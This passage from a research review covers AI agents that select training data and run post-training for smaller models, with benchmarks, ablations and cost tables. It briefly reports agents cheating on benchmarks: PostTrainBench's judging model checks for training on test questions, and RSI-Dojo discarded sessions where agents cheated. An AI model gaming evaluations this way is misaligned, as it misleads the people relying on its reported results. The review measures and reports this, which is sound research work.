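Round 2 made the model worse at medicine, so the agent went back to the checkpoint from round 1 and rebuilt the medical data. The third model was better than the original in every subject, although only the gains in medicine and code clearly exceed the noise. The agent responded well to feedback here, but the models from its last two rounds both lost the gain in maths.

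Such losses were common. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and target model, the round with the best feedback score came before the last one. Across those seven, 24 of the 35 subject scores on the held-out test were lower in the last round than in the best round. This is better evidence of regression than the count from RSIBench-Data, because the researchers identified the best round with one set of questions and measured the drop with another, so a lucky feedback score can't by itself create a drop on the held-out test.

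No checkpoint was best at everything. In 43 of the 45 combinations of agent, target model and subject, another round had a higher held-out score than the chosen one, by 2.0 points on average. Part of that gap is noise, because the highest of five noisy scores tends to be high partly by chance.

### Why mathematics got worse

The final models produced by Claude Code and Codex scored lower in maths than the originals for all three target models. Claude Code's losses were 6.7 points on Qwen, 4.9 on Ministral and 2.4 on Olmo. With CheetahClaw, Olmo's best maths score in any round was still 16.2 points below the original.

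Wang and colleagues traced the cause in one run of Claude Code on Olmo. Each round allowed 15 million tokens of training data, and the agent selected maths problems with concise solutions to fit in as many examples as possible. Olmo solves problems by writing long chains of reasoning, but after training on short solutions it wrote short ones, and its maths score fell by 20.1 points. In the second round, the agent trained the original model again, this time on long reasoning traces. The score recovered to slightly above its starting point with a seventh as many maths examples.

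The agent had tried to maximise the number of examples, but the length of the answers mattered more. It corrected this within one round of feedback, which is a success for the loop. In the same run, the agent noticed that finance was the only subject in which the model still reasoned at length after the first round, and it linked this to a set of economics questions with ten answer options. It added more of these questions, and then, when many answers ran out of space, more with shorter reasoning. The finance score on the feedback test rose from 18.8% to 22.4%, then 24.4%, then 26.0%.

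### How much of the gain is new ability

Claude Code's average gain of 2.3 points comes mostly from two of the 15 combinations of subject and target model. With Ministral as the target, scores rose by 14.8 points in medicine and 12.6 in code, which together make up about four fifths of the total gain. The average gain over the other 13 combinations was only about half a point.

The rise in medicine, from 23.7% to 38.5%, is also the hardest to interpret. Wang and colleagues point out that the original Ministral often didn't end its answer with the letter of an option, so the scoring program could not credit it. Part of the gain comes from learning to write the letter, which is useful but isn't medical knowledge.

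The held-out test was meant to rule this out, and the agent's instructions warned that teaching the answer format would "buy nothing" in the final result. But in four of the five subjects, the feedback questions and the held-out questions are two parts of the same benchmark, so a model that learns the format for one part also learns it for the other. This split guards against luck with particular questions and against leaked questions, but it doesn't test whether the model would do better on a different medical exam, for example. Only code uses two separate benchmarks, MBPP+ and HumanEval+. The agents' average gain of 3.2 points carried over there, although both benchmarks test writing short Python functions.

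RSIBench-Data offers less protection against overfitting because its final test repeats the tasks that guided the agent. A fresh run removes some luck but doesn't show whether the gains extend to other tasks. The agents were not allowed to train on the tasks, but they could read how the model had failed at each one and shape the data accordingly. Ding and colleagues kept separate tests and saw scores on unseen problems fall while the feedback score was still rising. Part of RSIBench-Data's large gains, such as the rise from 12% to 46% on SWE-bench Verified, would surely carry over to other tasks, but the small gains might not.

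### Agents go back to the datasets they know

If agents adapted the data to the target model, two runs on the same target should share more datasets than two runs on different targets. Wang and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard overlap, the number of datasets that two runs share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap averaged 0.24 between runs of the same agent and 0.07 between runs of different agents. For runs of the same agent, having the same target model did not increase the overlap, which was 0.23 with the same target and 0.25 with different targets.

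Each agent seems to favor its own set of datasets. Claude Code preferred newer ones, many of which contain long reasoning. Codex and CheetahClaw relied more on older ones, such as finance-alpaca. These preferences may come from the text about datasets in each agent's own training data, but nobody has tested that.

The agents also explored fewer new datasets per round as a run went on. In 49 of 50 logged rounds, the agent saw previews of the data but didn't open any example in full before settling on a pool of thousands.

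A human reviewer chose better training data than the agents in some cases. Wang and colleagues let an agent search and download as usual, then had the reviewer decide which examples to train on. On Ministral, the reviewer's selection raised the average over the five subjects by 12.2 points, compared with 5.3 for Claude Code, and the maths score rose from 38.9% to 65.7%. The reviewer beat the best agent by about one point on Olmo, but the agent was very slightly ahead on Qwen. The reviewer's choices also involved trade-offs, with science scores falling by 6.1 points on Qwen and 8.0 on Ministral.

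### The harness matters, but by how much?

The software around the model also affects the result. Wang and colleagues ran one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Max, in all three harnesses with Qwen3-4B-Base as the target. The average gain was 4.3 points in Codex, 2.6 in Claude Code and 0.2 in CheetahClaw.

The paper concludes that the harness deserves as much care as the model. That may be right, but each harness had only one run. In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.3 points in Codex with the same target model, at medium reasoning effort and averaged over three training seeds. It would be odd if DeepSeek's model were really four points better at this job. More likely, single runs differ by several points, so the gaps between harnesses could be partly due to chance.

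In *AutoSFT*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) show more clearly what a harness can change. They first had GPT-5.5 run the whole loop alone in Codex to teach Qwen3-1.7B-Base to follow instructions. Its best result came in round 9, and the next 23 rounds did not improve on it. In every round, the agent changed only how much of each category of examples to use, which it described with 22 different expressions, from "reweight" to "concentrate". It never repaired an example, replaced an answer or wrote a new example, though it could have done all three. Logs and other output also filled its memory, so the software had to condense the history ten times.

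He and colleagues then added four helper agents. One read the training data, one the failures, one the training curves and one the history of earlier rounds. Each proposed a change, and the main agent made the decision. Over 30 rounds, the best score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, was 67.1% with the helpers and 60.6% without them. Even with 50 rounds, the lone agent reached only 62.4%. With the helpers, more than half of the changes repaired examples or replaced their answers. Each setup was run only once, and the scores come from the same test that guided the agents. But extra attempts don't explain the lead, because the lone agent had more of them.

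### Feedback compared with guessing

*MM-DataLoop* (Peng, Ju and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether feedback helps by comparing a search that uses it with one that doesn't. The trained model was Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that handles images. People and a language model made the decisions together, so the search was only partly automatic. Over 34 rounds, the average score on five tests rose from 57.7 to 63.0.

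The comparison started from the round 23 recipe, which scored 62.46. It tested eight further changes guided by the results so far, and two sets of eight random changes from the same starting point.

| Eight changes to the same recipe | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Guided by earlier results | 62.95 | 62.13 |
| Random, from all known operations | 62.64 | 62.35 |
| Random, from operations known before round 23 | 62.73 | 62.24 |

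Guided search found the best single recipe, but its average score was the lowest, and none of the differences is statistically significant. On average, both guided and random changes made the recipe worse. The best guided change removed 9,967 examples that a checking model had flagged, but removing the same number at random gave similar scores of 62.42, 62.87 and 62.93 in three trials.

Eight tries are too few to show a modest advantage, and the recipe was already well tuned by then. Earlier in the search, when there was more to fix, feedback led to useful discoveries, such as a misplaced image marker that had ruined one of the first datasets. Ding and colleagues also found that their agents did better with the full system than with reduced feedback. Feedback seems to help most when something is plainly wrong, and much less when the remaining differences are about as small as the noise.

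Agents may also read too much into single results. *CaliMem* (2026) describes a basic agent that selected data from biological experiments. When it cut the number of control cells from 1,000 to 500 and the score fell, it noted 1,000 as a lower limit. The paper points out that this result held only for the way the agent was then dividing up the other cells. Such a false rule stays in the notes and keeps the agent from trying options that might have worked later. Agents that also control the training are no more flexible. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that only 2.1% of successive training runs changed the basic strategy.

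### What keeping the best checkpoint can do

An agent whose data revisions don't reliably help can still deliver a good model if it saves every checkpoint and returns the best one. In ParetoRSI-Gym, choosing Claude Code's checkpoints by feedback score instead of taking those from the last rounds raised the gain from about 1.0 point (averaged from the published scores) to 2.3 points, without improving any dataset.

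An agent's best score tends to rise with more attempts even if the agent learns nothing. If the quality of attempts varies roughly normally, the best of two is expected to be 0.56 standard deviations above the average, the best of four 1.03, and the best of ten 1.54. This is also why the best of ten random selections beat the average one in Curation-Bench. A rising curve of best scores therefore doesn't show that an agent is learning from its results. If it were, the average would rise too, because each attempt would tend to be better than the last.

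The rule also offers limited protection because it relies on noisy feedback scores. The GPQA checkpoint, for example, had a feedback score of 64% but then scored 52%. The rule can prevent a result worse than the untrained model only if that model is one of the candidates. In RSIBench-Data, four of the 24 runs ended with a model that scored below the untrained one, and the Kimi agent chose a checkpoint that scored 22% when the untrained model scored 33%.

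Above all, the rule requires many attempts, which is practical when training takes an hour or two, as in most of these experiments. It would be impractical to repeat Olmo 3's 47 days of pretraining ten times and keep the best result. For a run of that size, an agent has to get the data right in small trials, and the results of those trials have to predict the results of the full run.

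## What happens when agents control the whole of post-training?

In most of the experiments so far, the agent could change the data but not the training setup. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) removed that limit. Its agents receive a base model, a target test, one H100 chip and ten hours. They get no starter code, data or training settings, but they may search the web, download datasets and use any training method.

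The benchmark pairs each of four base models, which have 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with each of seven tests, so an agent has to produce 28 trained models. AIME 2025 and GSM8K test mathematics, GPQA tests science, and HumanEval tests coding. BFCL tests function calling, in which the model reads a request and a function's description and has to write a correct call with the exact argument values. ArenaHard-Writing covers creative writing and HealthBench-Easy covers conversations about health, and GPT-5-mini grades the answers to both.

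An agent may run the target test any number of times, so picking a checkpoint that scored well by chance can inflate the result here too. The agent is not allowed to train on the test questions or submit somebody else's model. A judging model checks the code for both violations, and a run that breaks either rule gets the untrained model's score.

### How the average works

Rank and colleagues first average the scores on each test over the four base models. They then give test i the weight

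wᵢ = 1 / (Iᵢ − Bᵢ),

where Iᵢ is the average score of the official instruction-tuned models, which the makers of the base models released as assistants, and Bᵢ is the average score of the untrained base models. The overall score is the weighted mean, Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

As a result, closing the whole gap between the base models and the official ones on any test adds 6.2 points to the overall score, whether that gap is 83.5 points, as on BFCL, or 27.5, as on AIME. One point on AIME therefore counts about as much as three on BFCL. Subtracting 7.5 (the base models' score) from an agent's overall score and dividing by 43.6 gives the average share of the gap that the agent closed.

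### The first results

The best agent in March was Claude Code with Opus 4.6. Its models scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official ones.

| Test | Weight | Base models, standard prompts | Base models, few-shot | Opus 4.6's models | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 0.23 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GPQA | 0.22 | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench-Easy | 0.18 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
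| HumanEval | 0.11 | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | 0.09 | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 0.09 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL | 0.07 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Overall | | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The base models score 7.5% with the benchmark's standard prompts, which use a chat format and, except on GSM8K, include no worked examples. Without any further training, the same models score 18.1% when the prompt includes a few examples and doesn't use a chat format. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test where guessing would give 25%, they score 8.5% with the standard prompts, mostly because they don't answer in the required form.

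Putting a few examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) closes about a quarter of the gap without any training. The models Opus 4.6 trained beat the few-shot score by 5.1 points, entirely because of function calling. On the other six tests combined, they did slightly worse than an untrained model with few-shot prompting. Rank and colleagues had expected agents to reach the 30% range fairly easily, just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers.

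### Why one test is easier than an assistant

An agent beat the official model in three pairings of base model and benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, while Google's own version scores 67%. With SmolLM3-3B, an agent reached 91%, compared with 84% for the official version. An agent-trained Gemma scored 33% on GPQA and the official version 31%, a difference small enough to be chance.

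The makers were solving a harder problem than the agent was. Google had to produce one model that could chat, reason, write code, work in many languages and refuse dangerous requests. The agent could train its model only on function calls, and nobody checked whether that model could still do anything else. Function calling also suits a short training run because answers must follow a strict format, and the base models fail mainly by getting that format wrong.

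The official overall score of 51.1% comes from four models that were each tested on all seven benchmarks, while an agent's score comes from 28 specialist models, each tested on only one. An agent that had to produce four general models would presumably score lower. In ParetoRSI-Gym, where one model had to improve in five subjects at once, Claude Code gained only 2.3 points on average. But the agents were also at a disadvantage, because they had ten GPU-hours and official post-training takes thousands.

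### Scores since March

The conference version of *PostTrainBench* already reported a score of 27.9% for the best agent. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) gives more recent scores. It presents its own system and takes the results for general agents from the benchmark's public releases.

| Agent and model | Published | Score | Average share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | March 2026 | 9.9 | 6% |
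| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | March 2026 | 17.1 | 22% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 23.2 | 36% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | in the November table | 27.2 | 45% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | in the November table | 28.6 | 48% |
| Claude Code, Kimi K3 | in the November table | 32.0 | 56% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | in the November table | 32.9 | 58% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | in the November table | 36.2 | 66% |
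| TrainExplorer, GLM-5.2 | November 2026 | 39.0 | 72% |

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), also published in November, lists Opus 4.8 at 33.8 but matches TrainExplorer's table on GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Kimi K3. The benchmark's team tightened the rules in July, but the scores for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed by little more than a point between the March and November lists. The team has also run Claude Fable 5, which is missing from TrainExplorer's table, so the best score may well be higher than the table shows.

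GPT-5.6 Sol's models beat the few-shot base models on all seven tests, so the progress goes beyond better formatting. They scored 64% against 31.5% on HumanEval and 69% against 45% on GSM8K. They are still far behind the official models on AIME (7.5% against 29.2%) and creative writing (26% against 70%).

The ranking is less certain than the trend because scores on BFCL, the function-calling test, vary so widely. Kimi K3's models averaged 9.7% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged 94.4%. That gap contributes 6.3 points to the difference in overall scores, more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 4.3-point overall lead, so Kimi K3 was ahead on the other six tests combined. Some low BFCL averages may come from disqualified runs rather than weak training.

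### How much of the work is data?

The agents nearly always chose supervised fine-tuning, though they could have tried many other training methods. In the March runs, only Claude models used reinforcement learning. Sonnet 4.6 added a GRPO stage in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Rank and colleagues found that the agents put their effort into choosing data and adjusting settings. Opus 4.6 wrote three to eight or more versions of its training script per task.

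One published run shows how the choice of data depends on training speed. Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B to solve HumanEval problems, and the base model solved none of the first 20. The agent found a collection of coding instructions on the web and wrote a filter to drop any example containing one of more than 70 function names from the test. Its main mistake was to then start training on 203,178 examples, more than it could get through in the time available. The run hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was only 38% complete. With about four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and doubled the batch size, and the model solved 28.7% of 150 problems. Two passes over 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%.

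Other early gains come mostly from fixing the training setup rather than from the agent's choice of examples. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 often trained with LoRA on a few hundred examples and left the end-of-answer marker unchanged, so the trained model kept writing when it should have stopped. Updating all the parameters instead of using LoRA and setting the marker correctly fixed much of the problem.

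Data seem to matter more on the open-ended tests. In Gao and colleagues' own runs, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never used a larger model as a teacher, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did in ten of its 28 runs, six of them on health or writing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also had the highest score of the agents they ran, 36.4%. The benchmark's rules allow using a larger model as a teacher if the teacher runs locally, but Gao and colleagues point out that copying a stronger model's answers is a relatively simple way to raise a score.

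### What happens when people add structure

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, gave agents written procedures for each stage of the work. They had seen agents join training examples together incorrectly or use the wrong chat template, which is the pattern of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. An agent using AutoTrainess works through the same cycle in every round:

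1. It reads the log of earlier rounds, names the main problem, and sets an objective and a criterion for success.
2. It chooses a source of data that fits the observed failures, such as a public dataset or examples written by a stronger model.
3. It builds the dataset by extracting, cleaning, rewriting or generating examples, after reading the test's own scripts to learn the exact format.
4. It checks how the finished examples look to the model and removes duplicates, corrupted text and possible test questions. It then approves the data, rebuilds them, or goes back and picks a different source.
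5. It trains the model with LlamaFactory, a standard training package, starting with a small trial run.
6. It tests the model, reads 15 randomly chosen answers and decides whether each kind of failure comes from the data, the training or the prompt format. Then it writes up the round in the log.

The choice in step 4 helps an agent tell a badly executed idea from a bad one. Without it, the agent can spend hours cleaning a dataset that was never going to help.

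These procedures raised the overall score from 23.2 to 26.9 with GPT-5.4 in Codex, and from 12.1 to 19.6 with the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the OpenCode harness. The gains are uneven across benchmarks. According to TrainExplorer's table, AutoTrainess's models reached 97% on BFCL, above the official models, but only 1.7% on AIME, the same as with no training.

Yu and colleagues then removed one part at a time, using only Qwen3-4B as the target model. The table also shows how many times the agent trained and then tested a model, and how many of these trials led to an improvement that it kept.

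| Procedures available to GPT-5.4 | Score | Trained and tested | Improvements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 86 | 5 |
| All | 32.6 | 111 | 7 |
| All except data | 29.1 | 95 | 4 |
| All except training | 20.2 | 58 | 7 |
| All except testing | 24.0 | 70 | 4 |
| All except planning and logging | 24.1 | 30 | 2 |

Removing the data procedures lowered the score by 3.5 points, and removing the training procedures lowered it by 12.4. These drops measure the value of the written advice, not the value of the data, because the agent still had to build a dataset in every version. They therefore don't show that data matter less than training. Without the advice, the agent generated new examples 4 times instead of 22, cleaned datasets 71 times instead of 95, and 12.7% of its training commands failed instead of 7.2%.

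The scores are not very reliable. Three of the reduced versions did worse than having no procedures at all, which is odd if each part helps. Perhaps the remaining instructions made little sense without the missing ones, but chance could also plausibly explain the result. Opus 4.6's overall score varied by about 1.8 points between runs of 28 models, and a score based on seven models should vary about twice as much. The loss of 3.5 points is within that range.

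### A tool that writes the examples

ANDES, by Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), handles most of the data work for the agent. The agent breaks the target down into general abilities and asks ANDES for examples of each, giving a description, the number of examples and a format.

The tool starts from a tree of more than 1,000 everyday and professional scenarios, such as preventing information leaks in cybersecurity. A language model rates how well each sampled scenario suits the requested ability. If the scenario suits it well, the tool writes a question that is set in the scenario and needs the ability; otherwise, it writes a general question about the scenario. The tool becomes more likely to sample topics that suit the request, and when it has used a topic too often, a model adds new scenarios to that topic. Another model criticises each answer and estimates from 1 to 5 how much work it would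 take to repair. The tool throws away the worst answers and rewrites the rest.

Finally, the tool checks samples of the new questions for repeated reasoning in different settings, a fault that is easy to miss. It reports any repeated patterns to the agent, which discards some of the examples and changes its next request. This addresses the lack of variety that Yujie Luo and colleagues saw in GPT-5.2's generated data.

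With ANDES, the agent GLM-4.7 scored 33.4 at the start of June, above Opus 4.7's 28.6. GLM-4.7 alone in OpenCode had scored 7.5, the same as no training, but better data explains only part of the difference. Wizwand's *General Reasoning Average on PostTrainBench*, a page that collects published results, lists about 20 for GLM-4.7 with only the surrounding software and 31.9 with ANDES. These figures appear to be for SmolLM3-3B alone, which scores 4.5 untrained. If so, the data tool accounts for somewhat less than half of the gain on that model. This is still the best available sign that data can add ten points or more here. Some of the gain may also be ability copied from the language models that write all the examples.

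DataMaster organises the search for data rather than writing the data itself. Gao and colleagues describe a system that keeps different attempts at a dataset as branches of a tree. All the branches share a pool of discovered sources and a memory of earlier evidence.

### Changing one thing at a time

To isolate the effect of each change, TrainExplorer changes only one data or training component per round and keeps everything else from an earlier version. One agent proposes the change, a second writes the code, and a third compares the new model's answers with the earlier model's and records what it learned. Before the first round, a planning agent picks candidate methods from a library of more than 300 research papers.

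Using GLM-5.2, TrainExplorer scored 39.0 and plain Claude Code scored 31.7. The models TrainExplorer trained did better on all seven tests, although almost half of the lead came from function calling. On Qwen3-1.7B alone, the full system scored 37.8. It scored 34.2 when it could change several things at once and 32.5 without the planning stage.

The planning also led TrainExplorer to change its approach more often. It switched its training objective or data source between 37.5% of successive runs, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. On HumanEval, for example, Claude Code reached its best score after a little over four hours and then kept adjusting the same mixture of examples without improving, while TrainExplorer went on to try reinforcement learning.

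TrainExplorer's designers chose papers for its library from seven areas, which match the benchmark's seven tests almost one for one. People had therefore prepared the system for this benchmark, and it might do less well on a task that has no similar set of papers to draw on.

### Training a model to do post-training

AutoTrainess, ANDES and TrainExplorer improve the tools around an agent without changing its model. Gao and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on records of other agents doing post-training.

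Gao and colleagues first assembled a set of practice tasks. Their software collected papers from seven conferences over three years, along with tasks from InspectAI, an evaluation platform, and agents looked for those with a usable dataset and a way to score answers. This gave 547 candidates, of which 315 ran successfully. The researchers then dropped tasks with unreliable scores and tasks on which a weak model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and a strong one, GPT-5-mini, scored less than 10 points apart. They also dropped tasks on which both models scored above 80% or both scored below 20%. The final collection, RSI-Dojo, has 281 tasks.

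Stronger models then attempted these tasks in Codex, with up to five hours each and an extended version of AutoTrainess's instructions. Gao and colleagues removed sessions where the agent cheated, where the final model had not improved, or where the agent showed bad habits, such as repeatedly switching recipes without looking at any failures. They split the remaining 324 sessions into 1,240 training examples and fine-tuned two open models on them.

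| Agent | Score | Target pairings with a completed training run | Training runs that brought an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.7 | 10 of 28 | 2 of 13 |
| The same after fine-tuning | 16.5 | 24 of 28 | 29 of 247 (12%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.1 | 15 of 28 | 17 of 68 (25%) |
| The same after fine-tuning | 30.0 | 28 of 28 | 61 of 175 (35%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.8 | 28 of 28 | 108 of 522 (21%) |
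| GLM-5.2 | 29.5 | 28 of 28 | 57 of 140 (41%) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4 | 28 of 28 | 98 of 202 (49%) |

The larger model at first failed at almost half of the pairings but ended up roughly level with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, with a lead too small to mean much. The smaller model mainly learned to get training to run and to keep trying, since only about one in eight of its runs led to an improvement.

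These scores are not fully comparable with those on the leaderboard. All the agents in the table had AutoTrainess's standard instructions, and Gao and colleagues had already downloaded the datasets that other agents used in published runs. The fine-tuned models, which had no web search tool, could choose well from these datasets, but the experiment doesn't show that they could find good data by themselves.

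The choice of training examples mattered for the agent as well. Gao and colleagues compared their filters on a shorter benchmark with 12 pairings, where a score of 0 means no better than the base model and 100 means as good as the official model. The fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model scored 30.7 when they filtered sessions only for good habits, 26.1 when they filtered only for improved results, and 53.3 when they used both filters. More than half of the advantage over either single filter comes from function calling, which covers three of the 12 pairings, so the true difference may be smaller. But the direction agrees with AutoMaster, where successful recordings were also not automatically good examples.

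The filters also removed most attempts at hard mathematics, because these rarely improved the target model, and the fine-tuned agent made no progress on AIME in the shorter benchmark. The sessions contained no examples of learning from a larger teacher model, and the agent was weak on creative writing, where that method helps most.

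## What does agent-made training data cost?

Making training data with an agent has four costs. The agent uses tokens to read, plan and write code. Teacher models use more tokens to write examples, and target models use them to attempt draft tasks. Trial training runs and tests of the trained models take GPU time. People may also have to check the data. AutoDataBench prices only the agent's tokens, RSIBench-Data prices mostly the trial runs, and PostTrainBench prices the tokens and the GPU time, so their totals can't be compared directly.

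### The price of one usable task

A rejected task costs as much to write as a good one, so

cost per usable task = cost per session ÷ share of sessions that produce a usable task.

In AutoDataBench, a task is usable if it passes the gate and falls within the difficulty band. Kimi-k3 sessions cost $2.23 each, and 9 of the 48 produced a usable task, so each usable task cost about $11.90 ($2.23 ÷ (9/48)).

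| Agent | Cost per session | Usable tasks in 48 | Cost per usable task | Minutes per usable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-pro | $0.50 | 5 | $4.81 | 410 |
| qwen3.8-max | $1.53 | 7 | $10.49 | 283 |
| kimi-k3 | $2.23 | 9 | $11.88 | 244 |
| glm-5.3 | $3.50 | 9 | $18.69 | 258 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | $5.77 | 10 | $27.69 | 202 |
| kimi-k3, 180 minutes | $7.62 | about 29 | $12.62 | 230 |

The sessions all lasted about 45 minutes, but the most expensive agent cost eleven times as much as the cheapest. Gpt-5.6-sol scored about the same as kimi-k3 but cost 2.3 times as much per usable task. These prices are rough because there were so few usable tasks. For kimi-k3, nine successes in 48 are compatible with a true price from about $7 to $22 per usable task.

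The figure for glm-5.3 is an estimate. The actual bill was $746.55 because a cache that should have made repeated text cheaper never switched on. Haotian Luo and colleagues calculated that the bill would have been $168.20 with a working cache. This correction lowers the cost of a usable task from about $83 to about $19, so the cache failure affected the cost more than the choice of agent did.

### Why longer sessions cost about the same per task

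With 180 minutes and maximum reasoning effort, each kimi-k3 session cost 3.4 times as much and produced about 3.2 times as many usable tasks, so the cost per usable task barely changed.

In one long session, an agent can test and revise a single draft, while several short sessions produce new drafts that often go untested. For kimi-k3, the two approaches produced about the same number of usable tasks per dollar. Three short sessions would cost $6.69 and produce 0.56 usable tasks on average, while one long session cost $7.62 and produced 0.60.

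The cost per usable task can't stay flat if spending per session keeps rising. Even a perfect agent would have only about 91% of its tasks accepted, because a pass rate measured over six attempts is noisy. If spending doubled again, to about $15 per session, a usable task would cost at least $16.70.

### What the $12 leaves out

The published prices exclude the target model's attempts at each task and the judge's work. In 45-minute sessions, kimi-k3 submitted 5.3 tasks for every usable one, and the target model attempted each task six times, for a total of about 32 attempts per usable task. In 180-minute sessions, the total was about ten. If each attempt cost $0.50, as much as one of deepseek-v4-pro's writing sessions, the attempts would add $16 per usable task in the short sessions and $5 in the long ones. With these attempts included, the longer sessions are cheaper per usable task, unless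 the agent's extra test runs cancel out the savings.

Human checking could cost more than everything else. If a reviewer earns $60 an hour and spends 20 minutes on every submitted task, review adds $107 per usable task at 45 minutes and $33 at 180 minutes. Running the automatic tests first, so that the reviewer sees only tasks in the difficulty band, would reduce that to between $20 and $22.

The prices also exclude the work of the people who wrote the 24 original tasks and their environments. Some "usable" tasks fell within the difficulty band only by chance, so each task that really has the right difficulty costs more than these prices suggest.

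### What the trial runs cost

RSIBench-Data's agents ran their trials on Tinker, a rented service that trains and runs models. The median run cost $62.51 and took 6.55 hours. Costs ranged from $4.80 to $363.77, and times from 1.1 to 14.9 hours. The costs include only Tinker's charges for attempts that received a usable score. They exclude the agent's tokens and the example solutions by Opus 4.8.

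| Test | Most expensive run | Its final score | Cheapest run | Its final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | $195.90 | 46% | $55.61 | 33% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | $363.77 | 22% | $56.87 | 6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | $300.49 | 9% | $17.54 | 2% |
| GPQA Diamond | $27.92 | 56% | $4.80 | 64% |
| AIME 2026 | $121.21 | 49% | $8.50 | 33% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | $186.96 | 12% | $69.07 | 20% |

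The most expensive run beat the cheapest on four of the six tests, including all three software tests. But on Terminal-Bench the cheapest run produced the best model from any of the four agents, and on GPQA the most expensive run left the model worse than before training. Higher spending may help with software repair, but it didn't reliably produce a better model.

The agents spent some of the money on attempts that came after their best one. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Terra reached its best score after spending $90.23, then spent another $96.74 without improving on it. Sonnet 5 spent $81.77 after its best attempt. A rule to stop after a few disappointing attempts would have saved money here, but it would also have ended Sonnet 5's AIME run before its 40-point jump.

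More reasoning also made the trials more expensive. On SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 5's Tinker bill rose from $181.70 to $401.70 at maximum reasoning effort, though the final model was much better. But Meng and colleagues estimate that Kimi K2.6's unsuccessful attempt to improve itself cost $738.69 over 12.3 hours.

### Tokens and GPU time in PostTrainBench

Rank and colleagues put the GPU cost at up to $30 for one pairing of base model and test, or $840 for all 28, assuming $2.50 to $3 per hour for an H100. They also give the cost of the agents' tokens "per run". A run probably covers all 28 pairings, because a published session with Opus 4.5 on one pairing cost only $4.62.

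| Agent, March 2026 | Token cost per run | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max in Claude Code | about $910 | 7.4 |
| Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | $600 to $750 | 23.2 |
| Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | about $420 | 17.1 |
| GLM-5 in OpenCode | about $170 | 13.9 |
| Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | about $85 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.2 in Codex | under $35 | 21.4 |

Qwen3 Max cost the most, yet the models trained on its data scored no better than untrained ones. GPT-5.2 came within two points of Opus 4.6, a gap that could be due to chance, at about a twentieth of the token cost. Tokens cost nearly as much as the GPUs with Opus 4.6 but were only a small part of the total cost with GPT-5.2.

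More reasoning had mixed results. GPT-5.1 Codex Max used almost twice as many tokens at high reasoning effort as at medium, but its score fell from 19.7 to 17.2. GPT-5.3 Codex used 2.8 times as many, and its score rose from 13.8 to 17.8. More GPU time didn't always help either. Agents reached about 10 to 12% after one hour, and Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, about halfway through its GPU budget.

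All these agents are now old, and the dollar amounts will soon be out of date. The research group Epoch AI points out that the price of using a model at a given capability level falls fast. GPU time for the trial runs may therefore become a larger share of the total cost.

### The same computing time without an agent

In Curation-Bench, the human-designed selection method LESS roughly matched Opus 4.7. LESS needs ten times as many GPU-hours to select the data as the final training takes, the same amount as ten rounds with an agent. It has to assess every candidate, so it needs more compute as the pool grows, whereas an agent's compute depends mainly on the number of rounds and how many examples it selects.

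Skipping the search is cheaper. Ten rounds of training on 10,000 examples take about as much computing as one round on 100,000. Kang and colleagues also trained the model on 100,000 random examples, and it scored 33.7, the same as with Opus 4.7's best selections. The agent's search therefore saved nothing for a team that trains one model once and has plenty of data. The search is worthwhile if the team will train many models on the selected data, or if each example is expensive to produce.

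Testing also accounts for a large part of the cost. In Curation-Bench's image-caption experiment, each round took about two hours of training and two hours of testing on one H100. At $3 an hour, ten rounds would cost $120, half of it for testing.

### What human-written tasks cost

The $12 cost of a usable task from kimi-k3 is far below what people in the industry expect to pay. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicts that the cost per reinforcement-learning task will rise about fivefold within a year, to a few thousand dollars. Mechanize works in this market, so it has an interest in high prices, and it bases its argument on the cost of computing rather than on prices paid.

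The argument itself is sound, though. An attempt at a difficult task produces about 100,000 tokens, which cost $1.50 at the $15 per million that xAI charged for Grok 4. If a model attempts the task 300 times during training, the attempts cost $450. A defective task wastes that $450, so a developer may sensibly pay much more for a good one. By the same reasoning, a cheap task made by an agent saves money only if it is as good as the expensive one.

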